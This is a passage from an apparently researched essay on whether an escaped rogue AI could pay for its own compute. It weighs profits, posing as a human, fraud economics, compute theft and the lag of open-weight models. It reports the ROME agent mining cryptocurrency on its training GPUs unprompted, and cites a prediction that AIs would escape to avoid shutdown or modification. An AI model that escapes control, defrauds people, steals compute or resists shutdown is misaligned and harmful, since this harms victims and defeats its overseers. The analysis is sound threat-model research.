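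A co-author of the paper replied that, by the same logic, monkeys would have nothing to fear from humans, since humans would reproduce until they too were living at subsistence. (This was probably the computer scientist David Duvenaud, who used a longer comparison with monkeys in another discussion of the paper.) Davidson answered that low wages matter because AIs wouldn't be able to save. "They'll spend all their wages renting compute to run themselves on," he wrote. The co-author said this sounded like the claim that "Corporations can never grow because they'll spend all their revenue on expenses". But some companies earn more than they spend, invest the difference and end up with lasting advantages.

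They were discussing AIs in general, most of them presumably legitimate, but a rogue AI that hoped to save money would have to rely on the same reply. Davidson partly conceded the point. He wrote that an AI can't save anything in the absolute Malthusian limit, but that wages probably won't be right at that limit, just as human wages mostly haven't been, though he thought they might be pretty close. His critic then suspected that they had been talking past each other, because the critic had meant to argue that people wouldn't keep more money than AIs in that limit either.

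Davidson and his critic can both be right about profits. In a crowded trade such as restaurants, a typical owner may earn little more than a salary while a few chains grow enormous. Competition removes the profit of a seller that anyone can replace, so a rogue AI's profits would depend on whether it had something its competitors lacked. Davidson's critic named returns to scale and network effects as such advantages, and companies also keep profits through private knowledge and reputation.

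Returns to scale exist when a seller's cost per unit falls as it sells more. They are the main reason the rogue AI's program costs $10 rather than $6, and they favor its competitors. The competitors can also sign long contracts for cheap chips and spread the cost of writing their software over all their sales.

A service has network effects when it becomes more valuable as more people use it. Sellers go to an online marketplace because the buyers are there, and buyers go because the sellers are there, so a newcomer has trouble attracting either, even with equally good software. A rogue AI would find it hard to run a marketplace under its own name, since hosts and payment companies could cut it off. A marketplace that runs as a program on a public blockchain is harder to shut down, because the program can hold money and charge fees without a company behind it. An AI that set up a popular one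 might collect fees for years. But it would compete for users with legitimate teams that could advertise and answer to a regulator, and users could leave if they learned who was collecting the fees.

Private knowledge would be easier for a rogue AI to use, because it could profit without customers. One commenter on Xu and Shulman's essay noted that the employee who knew the hedge fund's strategies could start a fund. An AI with a good trading strategy could similarly trade cryptocurrency, where the other side of the trade would not ask for references. But it would need capital. Suppose it has $10,000 and a strategy that returns 5 percent a month, which would be extraordinary. It would make $500 in the first month, while renting a chip full-time at $2.50 an hour would cost about $1,800. It would need $36,000 in capital to cover that rent. It could instead run for two hours a day, which would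 cost about $150 a month, and save the other $350. If the strategy kept working, it could make the AI quite rich in a few years.

Trading strategies usually stop working once enough traders find them. Legitimate funds would have AI as good as the rogue's, along with better data and faster connections to the exchanges. The strategies most likely to last are those too small for a large fund to bother with, and an AI with too much money for them would have to look for others. Private knowledge could therefore plausibly support a rogue AI and perhaps give it modest savings, but to earn big returns it would have to know something that many well-funded competitors with similar models had missed.

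Reputation doesn't require a legal name, since a pseudonymous programmer with years of good work can charge good rates. Suppose a few clients trust the rogue AI enough to pay $20 for a program that strangers sell for $6, and it makes $10 on each after compute costs. If together they want 30 programs a month, it earns $300 a month, enough to fund a new copy every six months.

Small markets like this one don't help an AI multiply. The existing clients already get all the programs they want, so a new copy has to find its own clients and earn their trust, starting at the $6 price and losing $4 a program while it does so. The earlier calculation of 64 copies after a year assumed that every copy earned as much as the first. With $300 a month from a fixed group of clients, the original could pay to start two copies in a year, and both might go broke looking for work. A population of rogue AIs could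 spread out across the many niches, but companies' agents would be searching the same niches and could offer contracts and refunds.

A pseudonymous seller that lost its account would also lose everything it had built up under that name. A company whose website goes down can show its registration papers and get a new site. A rogue AI would again be unknown to buyers, and might have to start over each time a platform removed it.

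A human partner could give the AI a legal identity by registering a company and running it as a front. The company could then sign contracts, sue people who didn't pay and build a reputation that would survive the loss of a server. But it would legally belong to the partner, who could keep the profits or sell the business, and the AI could hardly take the dispute to court. The AI might have some leverage if the partner depended on its work or feared what it could reveal. Otherwise, the partner would probably want a large share.

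The law on AI ownership could change. Davidson considers AI-only companies that can own property, make profits and lobby governments. He would want a human to ultimately own such a company unless there was strong evidence that its AIs were deeply aligned. The forum essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* discusses AIs that have their own aims but aren't powerful enough to take over. It predicts that they would try to gain some autonomy, possibly by escaping, because their owners could modify them or shut them down at any time. If governments let AIs own property, an AI with unusual knowledge could profit from it openly. But this would mainly help AIs that obeyed the law, and a rogue AI would face more competition from them.

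Davidson's critic also suggested that machines could blur the difference between business spending and spending on themselves. A rogue AI with no profit on paper might still pursue its own aims by recording the spending as a business cost, as an owner might charge a holiday to the firm. It can only do this if the price is high enough to cover the extra spending. If the program sells for $6 and costs $10 to write, a private project makes the loss larger, and a competitor without one can charge less.

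One participant in the same discussion argued that some AIs would get rich because of where they worked. Most people can't buy shares in the leading AI companies before they go public, the participant wrote, and most AIs would probably be shut out too. But AIs inside the fastest-growing new companies could copy themselves quickly and build on their advantage. Another participant asked why those AIs would grow faster than people who had the same access and their own AI assistants, and the replies did not settle the question. This route would be harder for a rogue AI, which would first have to get inside such a company. If it did, perhaps by passing as a legitimate model, it would no longer depend on selling its own work.

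### Posing as a person

Some buyers will not accept AI work however good it is. A law may require a licensed person to sign a document, a contract may forbid the use of AI, or a customer may want a human translator. These buyers pay what a person charges. Restrepo's formula doesn't apply to that price, because companies with AI labor can't openly sell to them.

A rogue AI that passed itself off as a person could charge human prices. If the client insists that a human write the program and pays the old price of $120, the AI's costs are still $10 and it keeps $110. The work itself would be lawful, but the deception usually would not be, and would often be fraud.

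North Korea's government has tried something similar with human workers, placing skilled programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities and taking much of their pay. In a May 2022 advisory, the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI warned that some of these workers earned more than $300,000 a year, and that a team could bring in more than $3 million. In 2024 the panel of experts that monitored sanctions for the United Nations Security Council reported an estimate of $250 million to $600 million a year for the whole program. Accounts of that estimate put the workforce at roughly 4,000, which would mean $62,500 to $150,000 per worker, about what ordinary programmers earn. The estimates are rough because the workers and their employers have reasons not to report the income.

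At $2.50 a GPU-hour, $250 million to $600 million would keep about 11,000 to 27,000 chips running all year. A rogue AI with that income could do a great deal, although the largest AI companies have far more chips. The case is good evidence that employers can pay human wages to impostors for years, even while several governments are looking for them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the North Korean workers are people and can act like people when an employer wants to talk to them. Their government can also train them, absorb losses and recruit helpers abroad, though American courts have jailed some of those helpers. Above all, they have been competing in a job market where most programmers earned good wages, whereas a rogue AI would be applying after cheap AI labor had put many programmers out of work.

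People who lose their jobs to AI will look for work that AI companies can't take, which will push down wages there. Barnett's formula for Epoch AI gives a rough idea of how far. If *a* is two thirds and no capital is added, doubling the number of workers in a trade cuts the wage by about a fifth. If the price of a reserved program moves with the wage, it falls from $120 to about $95. If one worker in 20 starts out in reserved work and all the others lose their jobs and move into it, the price falls to about $44. Crowding would probably be milder than that, since not everyone would lose their job at once and some would retire or live on savings. Barnett begins by noting that two centuries of automation have raised wages without causing lasting mass unemployment, which is why most economists expect new jobs to appear.

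Even at $44 the impostor would keep $34 on each program. If a program takes a person four hours and nobody will work for less than $10 an hour, the price also can't stay much below $40, however many people want the job. An AI that costs $10 to run would still make about $30 a program. So competition from honest human workers wouldn't remove the reward for pretending to be one.

Dishonest human workers could remove most of the profit a rogue AI makes by selling its work as human. A freelancer with a real name and bank account can have a legitimate AI write the program for $6, spend 15 minutes checking it and submit it as her own. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the job costs her $11. Once enough freelancers do this, the price of "human" programs falls toward $11 and the rogue AI makes $1 on each, before paying for lost copies. The freelancer also has much less to hide, because a person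 really is there when the client calls. Rules that require a human signature would have the same effect, since the person who can sign would collect most of the fee and the AI doing the work would earn about what AI usually earns.

How long this takes depends on how hard the work is to enter. Someone can start offering remote programming or translation within weeks, and an AI could do those jobs most easily while posing as a person. Medical and law licenses take years to get, so pay in those fields would probably hold up longer. But each license belongs to a named person whom a client can look up, so a rogue AI would have to borrow or steal that person's identity, and the real license holder might notice.

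Clients would also check more carefully as impostors became common. A company that pays $120 for something it could buy for $6 has a reason for wanting a person, and it might spend some of the difference to make sure it gets one. It could ask people to interview or work at its office. Small clients may never bother to check, so some impostors would keep getting paid, as they do now. But the work most likely to keep paying human wages is work done in person, such as nursing or arguing a case in court, which a rogue AI running on rented servers can't do.

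## The case that crime and stolen compute would escape the competition

The price of a program falls to $6 because any company with chips can sell programs, but no lawful company sells fraud or extortion. AI developers train their models to refuse such work, and a company whose AI did it anyway would risk its business and prison for its managers. Legitimate AI labor could therefore become very cheap and plentiful without competing for criminal jobs. A rogue AI has no company to lose and need not refuse. If a criminal job pays $60 and costs it $10 in compute, it keeps $50, and new lawful AI companies would not reduce that profit.

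Stealing compute would help a rogue AI even more, because it could then sell ordinary programs without paying to rent the compute. Crime raises the AI's income, while stolen compute lowers its expenses, and the two have different limits.

### What criminals charge for risk

Illegal goods usually cost far more than they would in a lawful market. Reuter and Mark Kleiman's *Risks and Prices* (1986) gives the standard explanation. Drug sellers risk going to prison, losing their stock to the police, and being robbed or killed. They take those risks only for extra money, so the price includes a risk premium on top of the ordinary costs. Pollack and Reuter (2014), in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?*, concluded that prohibition itself raises prices far above legal levels. They found little evidence that raising the risk of arrest or seizure pushes prices up further, though they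 warned that the studies were few and had serious problems.

Suppose a human criminal uses an AI for a job that takes $6 of compute. He thinks one job in 2,000 will send him to prison, and he would want $100,000 to accept the sentence. That risk adds $50 to each job, so he won't work for less than $56. A rogue AI can't go to prison. It pays $10 for compute, and if the attention that crime attracts cuts the life of each copy from 90 days to 45, replacing lost copies adds $6.67 per job. If it charges $56, it makes a profit of about $39.

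That margin exists only because the AI's rivals are afraid of prison. Some criminals have much less to fear because they live in countries that won't prosecute them. If one of them puts his chance of prison at one in 20,000, he needs only $5 extra and will do the job for $11, and the rogue AI loses $5.67 at that price. The premium therefore depends on how much work the least frightened criminals can supply. Other rogue AIs would also push it down, since none of them would need the $50.

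The AI's human helpers can still go to prison, so if it needs a person to open a bank account or collect money, it will have to pay them extra for the risk.

### Seizure and dishonest partners

A rogue AI would also bear some risks more heavily than a human criminal, including the risk of losing money after stealing it. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, an FBI team tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases in 2025 and stopped $679 million out of $1.16 billion, or 58 percent. Those were cases that the team had a chance of catching, and the $679 million is about 3 percent of the $20.9 billion that all victims reported losing. More than half of the reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where there is often no bank to ask for a freeze. Losing stolen money is therefore a serious risk for an AI that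 relies on bank transfers and probably a smaller one for an AI that takes cryptocurrency.

Reuter and Kleiman noted that many of the risks of drug trafficking come from other people in the trade. Human criminals protect themselves with friends, family and the threat of violence. A rogue AI on rented servers has none of these. A partner who found out it was a rogue AI could blackmail it, and might also copy its weights, which could be worth far more than his share of any job.

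In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), the Microsoft researchers Herley and Florêncio tried to explain why sellers in online chat channels offered stolen card numbers for between 50 cents and $12, when each card might give access to thousands of dollars. They attributed the low prices to cheating among criminals. Buyers couldn't tell good numbers from worthless ones, and swindlers known as "rippers" took payment and delivered nothing, or sold the same number many times. Buyers offered less to allow for this, which drove honest sellers away and left a larger share of rippers. The economist George Akerlof had described the same spiral in the market for used cars.

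Herley and Florêncio compare the rippers' effect to a tax on every deal and show how high it could be. Suppose fraud on a card would bring in $350, but banks block 90 percent of it, which leaves $35. If the card sells for $3.50 and the buyer wants to double his money, he must collect an average of $7 per card, which implies that only one card in five is good. From 1,000 sales, the honest sellers receive $700 and the rippers $2,800. The figures are illustrative, because none of the studies Herley and Florêncio reviewed had observed a completed sale.

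People who found reliable partners stopped using the open channels, so the two researchers expected most of the profit to go to organized gangs. Newcomers dealt with strangers and paid the tax, and a rogue AI would start as a newcomer. Several copies of it that trusted one another could do much of the work as a gang, but they would still need outsiders to turn stolen accounts into money. In the listings the researchers cite, those outsiders asked for 8 to 50 percent of the total.

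### Criminals have AI too

Refusals by legitimate AI would not protect a rogue AI's income, because human criminals can use AI too. They can alter an open-weight model so that it refuses less, or mislead a commercial model about what its work is for. The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, and it describes scammers using AI to write scripts for fake romances, imitate a relative's voice and hold thousands of different conversations at once.

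The supply of criminal AI labor can therefore grow much as the lawful supply does, though with a risk premium. Competition can't lower the price of a scam, because victims don't choose the cheapest scammer, but more scammers mean that each one finds fewer people to rob.

Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, worked out what this does to income from phishing, the use of fake messages and websites to collect people's passwords. They borrowed their model from the economics of fishing. X is the pool of money that phishers could still steal, E is the total effort of all phishers, measured in hours, and H is the amount they steal per day. The pool refills at a rate f(X) as people put more money within reach. It changes according to

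$$\frac{dX}{dt} = f(X) - m\,H(X,E)$$

Each dollar stolen by phishers removes m dollars from the pool, where m is at least 1 because victims tend to guard their remaining money more carefully. The pool holds steady when the money removed equals the inflow f(X), so the total haul is H = f(X)/m. More phishing effort raises the haul at first, but past a certain point it depletes the pool so much that the haul falls, just as overfishing eventually reduces the catch.

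A single gang that controlled the whole pool would stop before that point. But no phisher can fence it off, so people keep joining as long as an hour of phishing pays better than whatever else they could do. They stop when

$$\frac{H(E)}{E} = a$$

where a is the cost of an hour of phishing, including the wage that the phisher gives up. On average, phishers then earn no more than they would have made elsewhere.

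In this invented example, the first hour of phishing each day brings in $100, and the return per hour drops by $1 for every 1,000 hours that phishers work.

| Cost of an hour of phishing | Hours worked per day | Total stolen per day |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | 40,000 | $2,400,000 |
| $50 | 50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| $20 | 80,000 | $1,600,000 |
| $5 | 95,000 | $475,000 |
| $2 | 98,000 | $196,000 |

When better tools cut the cost of phishing from $20 to $5, the first people to use them make a large profit. Then others get the tools, everyone phishes more, and total income falls by 70 percent. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said that automation lowers the barrier to entry and therefore the return.

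The risk premium still matters in this model because it is part of *a*. Suppose an hour of AI phishing costs a human criminal $2 in compute, and he wants $3 more for the risk. New criminals stop entering once an hour brings in only $5. A rogue AI that pays $2.50 an hour for compute and $1.67 to replace lost copies then makes a profit of 83 cents an hour, enough to fund an additional copy every 90 days. If the criminals want only $1 for the risk, an hour brings in $3 and the rogue AI loses $1.17.

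Herley and Florêncio argued that phishing was not too new in 2008 for the model to apply, citing earlier rushes for easy money. English privateers who robbed Spanish and French ships from 1625 made unusual profits for a time, but competition from newcomers eliminated those profits within four years. News of gold in the Klondike reached Seattle in July 1897, more than 100,000 people set out in the next six months, and by the summer of 1899 little gold remained.

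Another objection is that people would give up phishing if it paid so badly. The researchers replied that many probably do, but stories of easy money keep bringing in replacements, and some disappointed phishers earn more by selling tools to beginners. A rogue AI seeking a profit would therefore compete with hopeful people who work at a loss.

The model gives the opposite result when a crime is expensive to commit. In the table's first two rows, lowering the cost of effort raises phishers' total earnings because they have not yet depleted the pool. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing had long passed that stage. Crimes that need skilled people or weeks of conversation might not have, so AI could increase what criminals earn from them for some time.

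### How much money there is

Crime victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, 26 percent more than in 2024. Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates a colleague or supplier to divert a payment, accounted for $3 billion, and fake technical support for $2.1 billion. At $2.50 a GPU-hour, $20.9 billion would rent about 950,000 chips for a year. A rogue AI that took 1 percent of that money and had no helpers to pay could rent about 9,500.

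Phishing and related impersonation produced 191,561 complaints, more than any other crime, but only $216 million in losses, about 1 percent of the total. That is roughly what one would expect of a cheap crime that anyone can try. The loss figure understates what criminals gain from phishing, though, since a stolen password may lead to a larger theft that the FBI counts under another heading.

Estimates of criminal income vary widely, and Herley and Florêncio give several reasons why they tend to be too high. Surveys ask a few thousand people about a rare event, victims are more likely to respond, and nobody can check the amounts they report. In one survey, the US Federal Trade Commission excluded a respondent who claimed to have lost $485,000. Including that person would have raised the national estimate of identity theft losses from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

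One estimate of American phishing losses was based on measurements of what people did online. About 0.37 percent of 165 million users typed a password into a phishing site each year. The researchers assumed that half of those people lost money and that each victim lost $200, the median in a survey by the research company Gartner. The result was $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of Gartner's figure. The researchers said their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

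Estimates based on what criminals advertise have the same problem. The security company Symantec added up the asking prices of stolen card numbers and got $163 million, then estimated their potential worth at $5.3 billion by assuming a typical fraud of $350 on every card. Herley and Florêncio assumed that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers doubled their money, which gave $82 million. In another study they cite, a spam campaign of 350 million emails made 28 sales, worth $2,731.88 in total.

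People still scale up crime figures this way. According to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America put American losses in 2025 at $148.2 billion, over seven times the FBI's total. Its estimates for cryptocurrency crime and AI-enabled fraud are also about seven times the FBI's figures, so the federation seems to have applied the same multiplier to each. But victims of investment fraud probably report their losses at a different rate from people who lost $50.

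The FBI's total is still likely to be too low. Many victims never file a complaint, and some companies that report ransomware (software that locks their files until they pay) give no figure for their losses. Most complaints also come from the United States, while a rogue AI could steal from people anywhere. But victims lose more than criminals gain, because some of the money goes to helpers and some gets frozen.

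Recent trends don't clearly show that the money available to scammers is running out. Losses to investment scams rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $6.6 billion in 2024 and $8.6 billion in 2025. The average loss per complaint went from about $115,000 to $137,000 and back to $118,000, so the growth came mostly from more victims. The FBI says that organized groups in Southeast Asia run most cryptocurrency investment scams, using trafficked people as forced labor. These operations take money and organization to set up, which may have limited competition. Business email compromise looks closer to its limit, with annual losses between $2.8 billion and $3 billion over the same three years.

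### Whether AI brings in more per victim

The average complaint that mentioned AI in 2025 involved a loss of about $39,900, against $20,700 for all complaints. Most of the difference comes from the kind of crime, so these averages don't show that AI doubles the income from a scam. Investment scams, which cost victims the most, made up 19 percent of the AI complaints and 7 percent of all complaints. Without them, the average loss is about $14,500 for AI complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

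Comparing the same crime with and without AI gives a mixed picture. Each figure is the reported loss divided by the number of complaints.

| Crime | Average loss, complaints that mention AI | Average loss, all complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Investment | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Fake technical support | $33,900 | $44,700 |
| Romance and other confidence scams | $30,400 | $40,100 |
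| Phishing and impersonation | $12,800 | $1,100 |

The business email figure rests on only 135 AI complaints, so a few large thefts could account for it. The phishing comparison is also doubtful, because people who lost nothing may be less likely to check whether a message came from an AI. The FBI points out that many investment victims don't realize how much AI was involved, so the second column also contains an unknown number of AI scams.

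These figures are at most weak evidence that AI helps scammers take more from each victim, and they don't measure what a scam costs to run. AI may help scammers mainly by letting them approach far more people. That would benefit whoever adopted it first, but in Herley and Florêncio's model it would also bring the pool closer to exhaustion.

### Defense on the cheap

Legitimate AI labor can reduce criminal income without committing crimes, because people can use it to protect themselves. An AI could read a suspicious message before its recipient does, or question a customer who is about to send her savings to a stranger. In the model, this defense shrinks X, the pool of money within criminals' reach, so they steal less at every level of effort.

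Suppose a scammer spends 5 cents on each approach and one person in 10,000 falls for it, losing $1,000. He spends $500 per victim and makes a $500 profit. If AI defenses save 60 percent of his victims, he takes in only $400 for every $500 he spends and has to stop. Imperfect defenses can therefore end a scam with a thin margin. But a criminal who spends $500 to steal $100,000 would still take in $40,000 on average against the same defenses.

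The FBI has tried something similar with human agents. Its Operation Level Up identifies people who are being cheated in cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78 percent of whom did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them about $226 million, or almost $60,000 each. That is the bureau's estimate of its own program, and it relies on a guess about how much more people would have lost. Even if the estimate is several times too high, the average warning saved thousands of dollars, and an AI that looked for signs of a scam might cost cents.

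Defenders also have to persuade people. Someone who trusts a scammer may ignore the bank's warnings, and the elderly, who report the largest losses, may be the last to use new tools. Banks may not pay for defenses if the customer bears the loss. So cheap AI would probably eliminate low-margin mass scams first and do less against careful, expensive frauds on a few rich targets. A capable rogue AI would presumably choose these targeted frauds, where it would face fewer rivals but more determined investigators.

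### Stolen compute

A rogue AI that steals the 4 GPU-hours it needs for a program keeps the whole $6 sale price, or $1.50 per GPU-hour. If chips are so scarce that the program still sells for $120, the AI keeps all $120. Competition from lawful companies can't remove this margin, because they have to pay for their own compute.

Such an AI earns money only until the owner notices. At $1.50 an hour, a stolen chip brings in $360 in ten days, and the AI would have to hold it for 50 days to earn the $1,800 it needs to start a copy on rented hardware. It could instead run more copies directly on stolen chips, as long as it took over new chips faster than it lost old ones.

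Supply also limits compute theft. A renter can order another thousand chips, but a thief has to find unguarded ones, and the most valuable chips sit in data centers whose owners track how busy they are. A stolen day costs the owner $48 when a chip rents for $2 an hour and $960 when it rents for $40, so owners would watch more closely when theft paid best, and they could use cheap legitimate AI to do it. Anyone can go after unguarded machines, so a rogue AI would have to compete with human thieves for them.

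Stolen computing power hasn't always been very profitable. The spam campaign that earned $2,731.88 used about 75,000 hijacked machines. Herley and Florêncio calculate that the earnings come to roughly 50 cents per machine per year, compared with a commonly quoted rental price of $1 a day. The thieves had plenty of computing power but almost no customers. A chip that can write programs is worth far more than a hijacked home computer of that era, but a rogue AI would still have to sell the programs.

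Mining cryptocurrency requires no customers. Miners run calculations that keep a currency's records secure and receive coins in return. Mining usually pays less than renting out an AI chip, or the chips' owners would mine instead, but a thief pays no rent and can still profit.

An experimental Chinese agent, ROME, has already diverted chips to mining cryptocurrency, according to *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the team that built it. During training, ROME practiced tasks with software tools and the ability to run code. The firewall of Alibaba Cloud, which hosted the training servers, flagged security violations, including traffic that looked like mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred across several runs, and when the developers compared the times with their training logs, they found that the agent itself had used some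 of its training GPUs to mine, though its tasks neither included nor required mining.

The developers learned of the mining from the firewall, and nothing in the training results had alerted them. They describe the behavior as a side effect of training an agent to use tools freely, and they responded by adding training examples of agents choosing the safe course. ROME was not a rogue AI, since it never left its developers' control, and their account doesn't show that it wanted money or had any plan for the coins. They also don't report how much the mining earned. The incident is good evidence that an agent can divert compute without being told to, but much weaker evidence that it could support itself on the proceeds.

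## The case that the money would be made before prices fell

The formula p = αr gives the price of a program once companies sell programs as good as the rogue AI's. Until they do, a program sells for roughly what a human freelancer would charge. A critic can therefore accept that the price will end up at $6 and still expect a rogue AI to get rich, because it could save up a lot of money before the price falls that far.

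The earning window is the time between the first moment a rogue AI could earn a margin and the moment when companies widely sell legitimate AI labor as good as its own. The surplus the AI earns during the window is

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - c)\,q_t$$

where p_t is the price of a program in week t, c is what the program costs the AI, q_t is the number it sells that week, and T is the week the window closes. The competition argument is about the price after week T, so it puts no limit on S.

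Suppose the AI has one chip that runs all week and writes a program every four hours, which makes 42 a week. If the price falls evenly from $120 to the AI's cost of $10 over 17 weeks, the AI earns an average of $55 on each program, or about $39,000 in all. After that it would lose money on every program, but it still has the $39,000. (It would need 42 clients a week who were willing to buy from a stranger, so it would probably earn less.)

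The July 2026 forum comment about GPT-3 describes such a window, although the commenter was arguing that rogue AIs would struggle. Someone who had GPT-3 in 2011 could have got rich by selling product descriptions or customer service replies at the prices people charged for that work, but in 2026 the same business would lose to rivals with better models. GPT-3 is equally capable in both years, so its owner's earnings depend on how far it is ahead of the AI available to others.

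Another participant objected that future models might be much cheaper to run and still be able to copy themselves and raise money. The commenter answered that only the difference in ability mattered, and that cheaper models would be cheaper for the rogue AI's competitors too.

The owner in 2011 would have had a nine-year lead, since OpenAI did not publish GPT-3 until 2020. A rogue AI's lead would come from the laboratory that trained it, and other laboratories are usually months behind. The thought experiment is good evidence that a lead is worth money, but a rogue AI would have to make that money much faster.

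### How fast savings grow

Because sellers rent out compute by the hour, a rogue AI can reinvest its earnings almost at once, rather than saving a month's rent first as the earlier examples assumed. If it spends $10,000 on compute on Monday and sells the work for $10,500 by Sunday, it can spend $10,500 the next Monday. Its money doubles in about 14 weeks at 5 percent a week, or about 70 weeks at 1 percent.

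| Weekly return | Time to double | $10,000 after 17 weeks | After 30 weeks | After 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 weeks | $11,800 | $13,500 | $16,800 |
| 5% | 14 weeks | $22,900 | $43,200 | $126,000 |
| 10% | 7 weeks | $50,500 | $174,000 | $1.4 million |
| 20% | 4 weeks | $222,000 | $2.4 million | $131 million |

The bottom row is hard to believe, and higher returns soon give absurd results. An AI that pays $10 to write a program and sells it for $15 makes 50 percent. If clients paid within a week, it would turn $10,000 into about $380 million in 26 weeks. To keep going, it would have to rent about 900,000 chips and sell 38 million programs the following week, and it would run out of clients long before that. Even with enough clients, if they took a month to pay, the AI could reinvest only six times in the 26 weeks and would finish with about $114,000.

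Competition stops this growth only if it cuts the price of a program to the $10 it costs to make. If the price falls from $120 to $10.50, the rogue AI loses more than 99 percent of its margin but still makes 5 percent on each program, so its money doubles every 14 weeks as long as it finds enough clients and they pay within the week. At $10.10, its money doubles in 70 weeks. Below $10, it loses money on each program.

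The AI also has to keep its money and stay running. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent that pays its own way may still depend on one server or account, and that closing it can disable the agent however much money it holds. If the AI has no copy elsewhere and its host has a 5 percent chance of shutting it down each week, the AI has slightly less than an even chance of lasting the 14 weeks it needs to double its money at 5 percent a week.

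A rogue AI could also become more skilled. In the short fiction *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, agents pass better tools and strategies on to their descendants, and one agent has thousands of descendants six months later. Going from one agent to 2,000 in 26 weeks takes growth of about 34 percent a week. Better tools might help a family of rogue AIs keep its lead, but a company can also copy any improvement to all its agents, and it has many more agents looking for improvements.

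### Investors who start with more money

If rented chips earned 20 percent a week, legitimate investors would want to rent some too, and they could start with more than $10,000. At 5 percent a week, a rogue AI needs about 142 weeks to turn $10,000 into $10 million. A start-up with the same idea could raise $10 million and spend it within a few months. The price of the work would then fall while the rogue AI was still small.

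The July commenter used similar reasoning to explain why few people make the "passive income with AI" that clickbait articles promise. Anyone without unusual skills or knowledge competes with bigger organizations that have the same tools and want the same compute.

This answer is strong if the rogue AI runs on a model that anyone can use and its only advantage is a good idea. It is much weaker if nobody sells the AI's model, because investors would have to wait for somebody to train an equal one. The model's developer already has it and far more compute than the rogue AI, so the developer could end the AI's window for making money whenever it chose.

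### Spending the money on compute

A rogue AI that saved its earnings could keep them after the price of its work fell, and it could gain more by using them to secure scarce compute. Suppose it spent its $39,000 on 15,600 GPU-hours at $2.50 each, for use a year later, and the rent then rose to the $28.50 an hour that Patel calculated. Its hours would be worth about $445,000. It would no longer need a margin on its work, because it would profit from scarcity as chip owners do.

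It would be hard for a rogue AI to lock in today's price for computing power before rents rose. A cloud company would have to sell chip hours a year ahead at that price, then honor the deal when it could rent the same chips to others for eleven times as much. If the company broke the deal, an anonymous customer couldn't sue. The AI could buy chips instead, but it would need electricity, a person to install them and a building, which the police could search. In either case, sellers who expected higher rents would already have raised their prices, and the gain would last only until chip factories caught up with demand.

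### How soon others would sell the same work

A rogue AI running on a stolen model has an earning window only while nobody sells an equally good one. If the developer already sells the model, the rogue copy is no more capable than what customers can already buy, though it might still undercut the developer's marked-up price. If the developer has not released the model, the window lasts until the developer releases it, a rival company sells something as good, or an open-weight model catches up.

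Rival companies can match a new AI model very quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI calculates from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scores 155.3, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex 155.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6. The companies released these models within two weeks of one another in February 2026. A rogue copy of any of them would therefore have faced competition from similarly capable commercial models almost immediately.

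Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, about 2 points below Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The scores are uncertain, though. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6, about 148 to 159, overlaps with its range for GPT-5.5.

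Measurements since October 2025 put the lag at between about three and seven months:

| Measured by | What they compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber abilities | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Following furniture assembly in photos | About 7 months |
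| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber abilities | 6 to 7 months |

The Epoch AI figures, except the one for May, come from its *Open-weight models*, a running list of its studies. The figure from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, comes from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

*How far behind are open models*, by the people who run the WeirdML test, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If the four-month figure is too short by that much, the true lag is nearly eight months. The paper also warns that some private testers run Chinese open models through outside hosts, which may run them badly and make the lag look too long.

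The lag also depends on the job, because an open-weight model can compete for a job as soon as it does that job well enough. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same programming and agent tasks that Anthropic has built its revenue on. If they are right, open-weight models already limit what anyone can charge for many ordinary programs, though the best closed models are still ahead on harder ones.

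Together these figures suggest that an escaped model that nobody else sold would have about four to eight months before an open-weight model caught up, and less if a rival company released an equally capable model sooner. In 30 weeks, about seven months, a rogue AI that earned 5 percent a week and reinvested it would turn $10,000 into $43,200. At 20 percent a week it would have $2.4 million. The length of the lag matters less than the return the AI can get and how much work it can sell at that return.

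A rogue AI that runs on an open-weight model is at a disadvantage because open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Everyone else can download the same model on the same day, and customers of closed models have had something better for months. Its only chance to earn money before prices fell would be to find a use for the model sooner than others.

The lag between closed and open models works similarly in crime. AISI treats it as time for defenders of computer systems to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get the same ability without safeguards. A rogue AI running on open weights would face those defenses, while one running on stolen closed weights could attack while defenders were still preparing.

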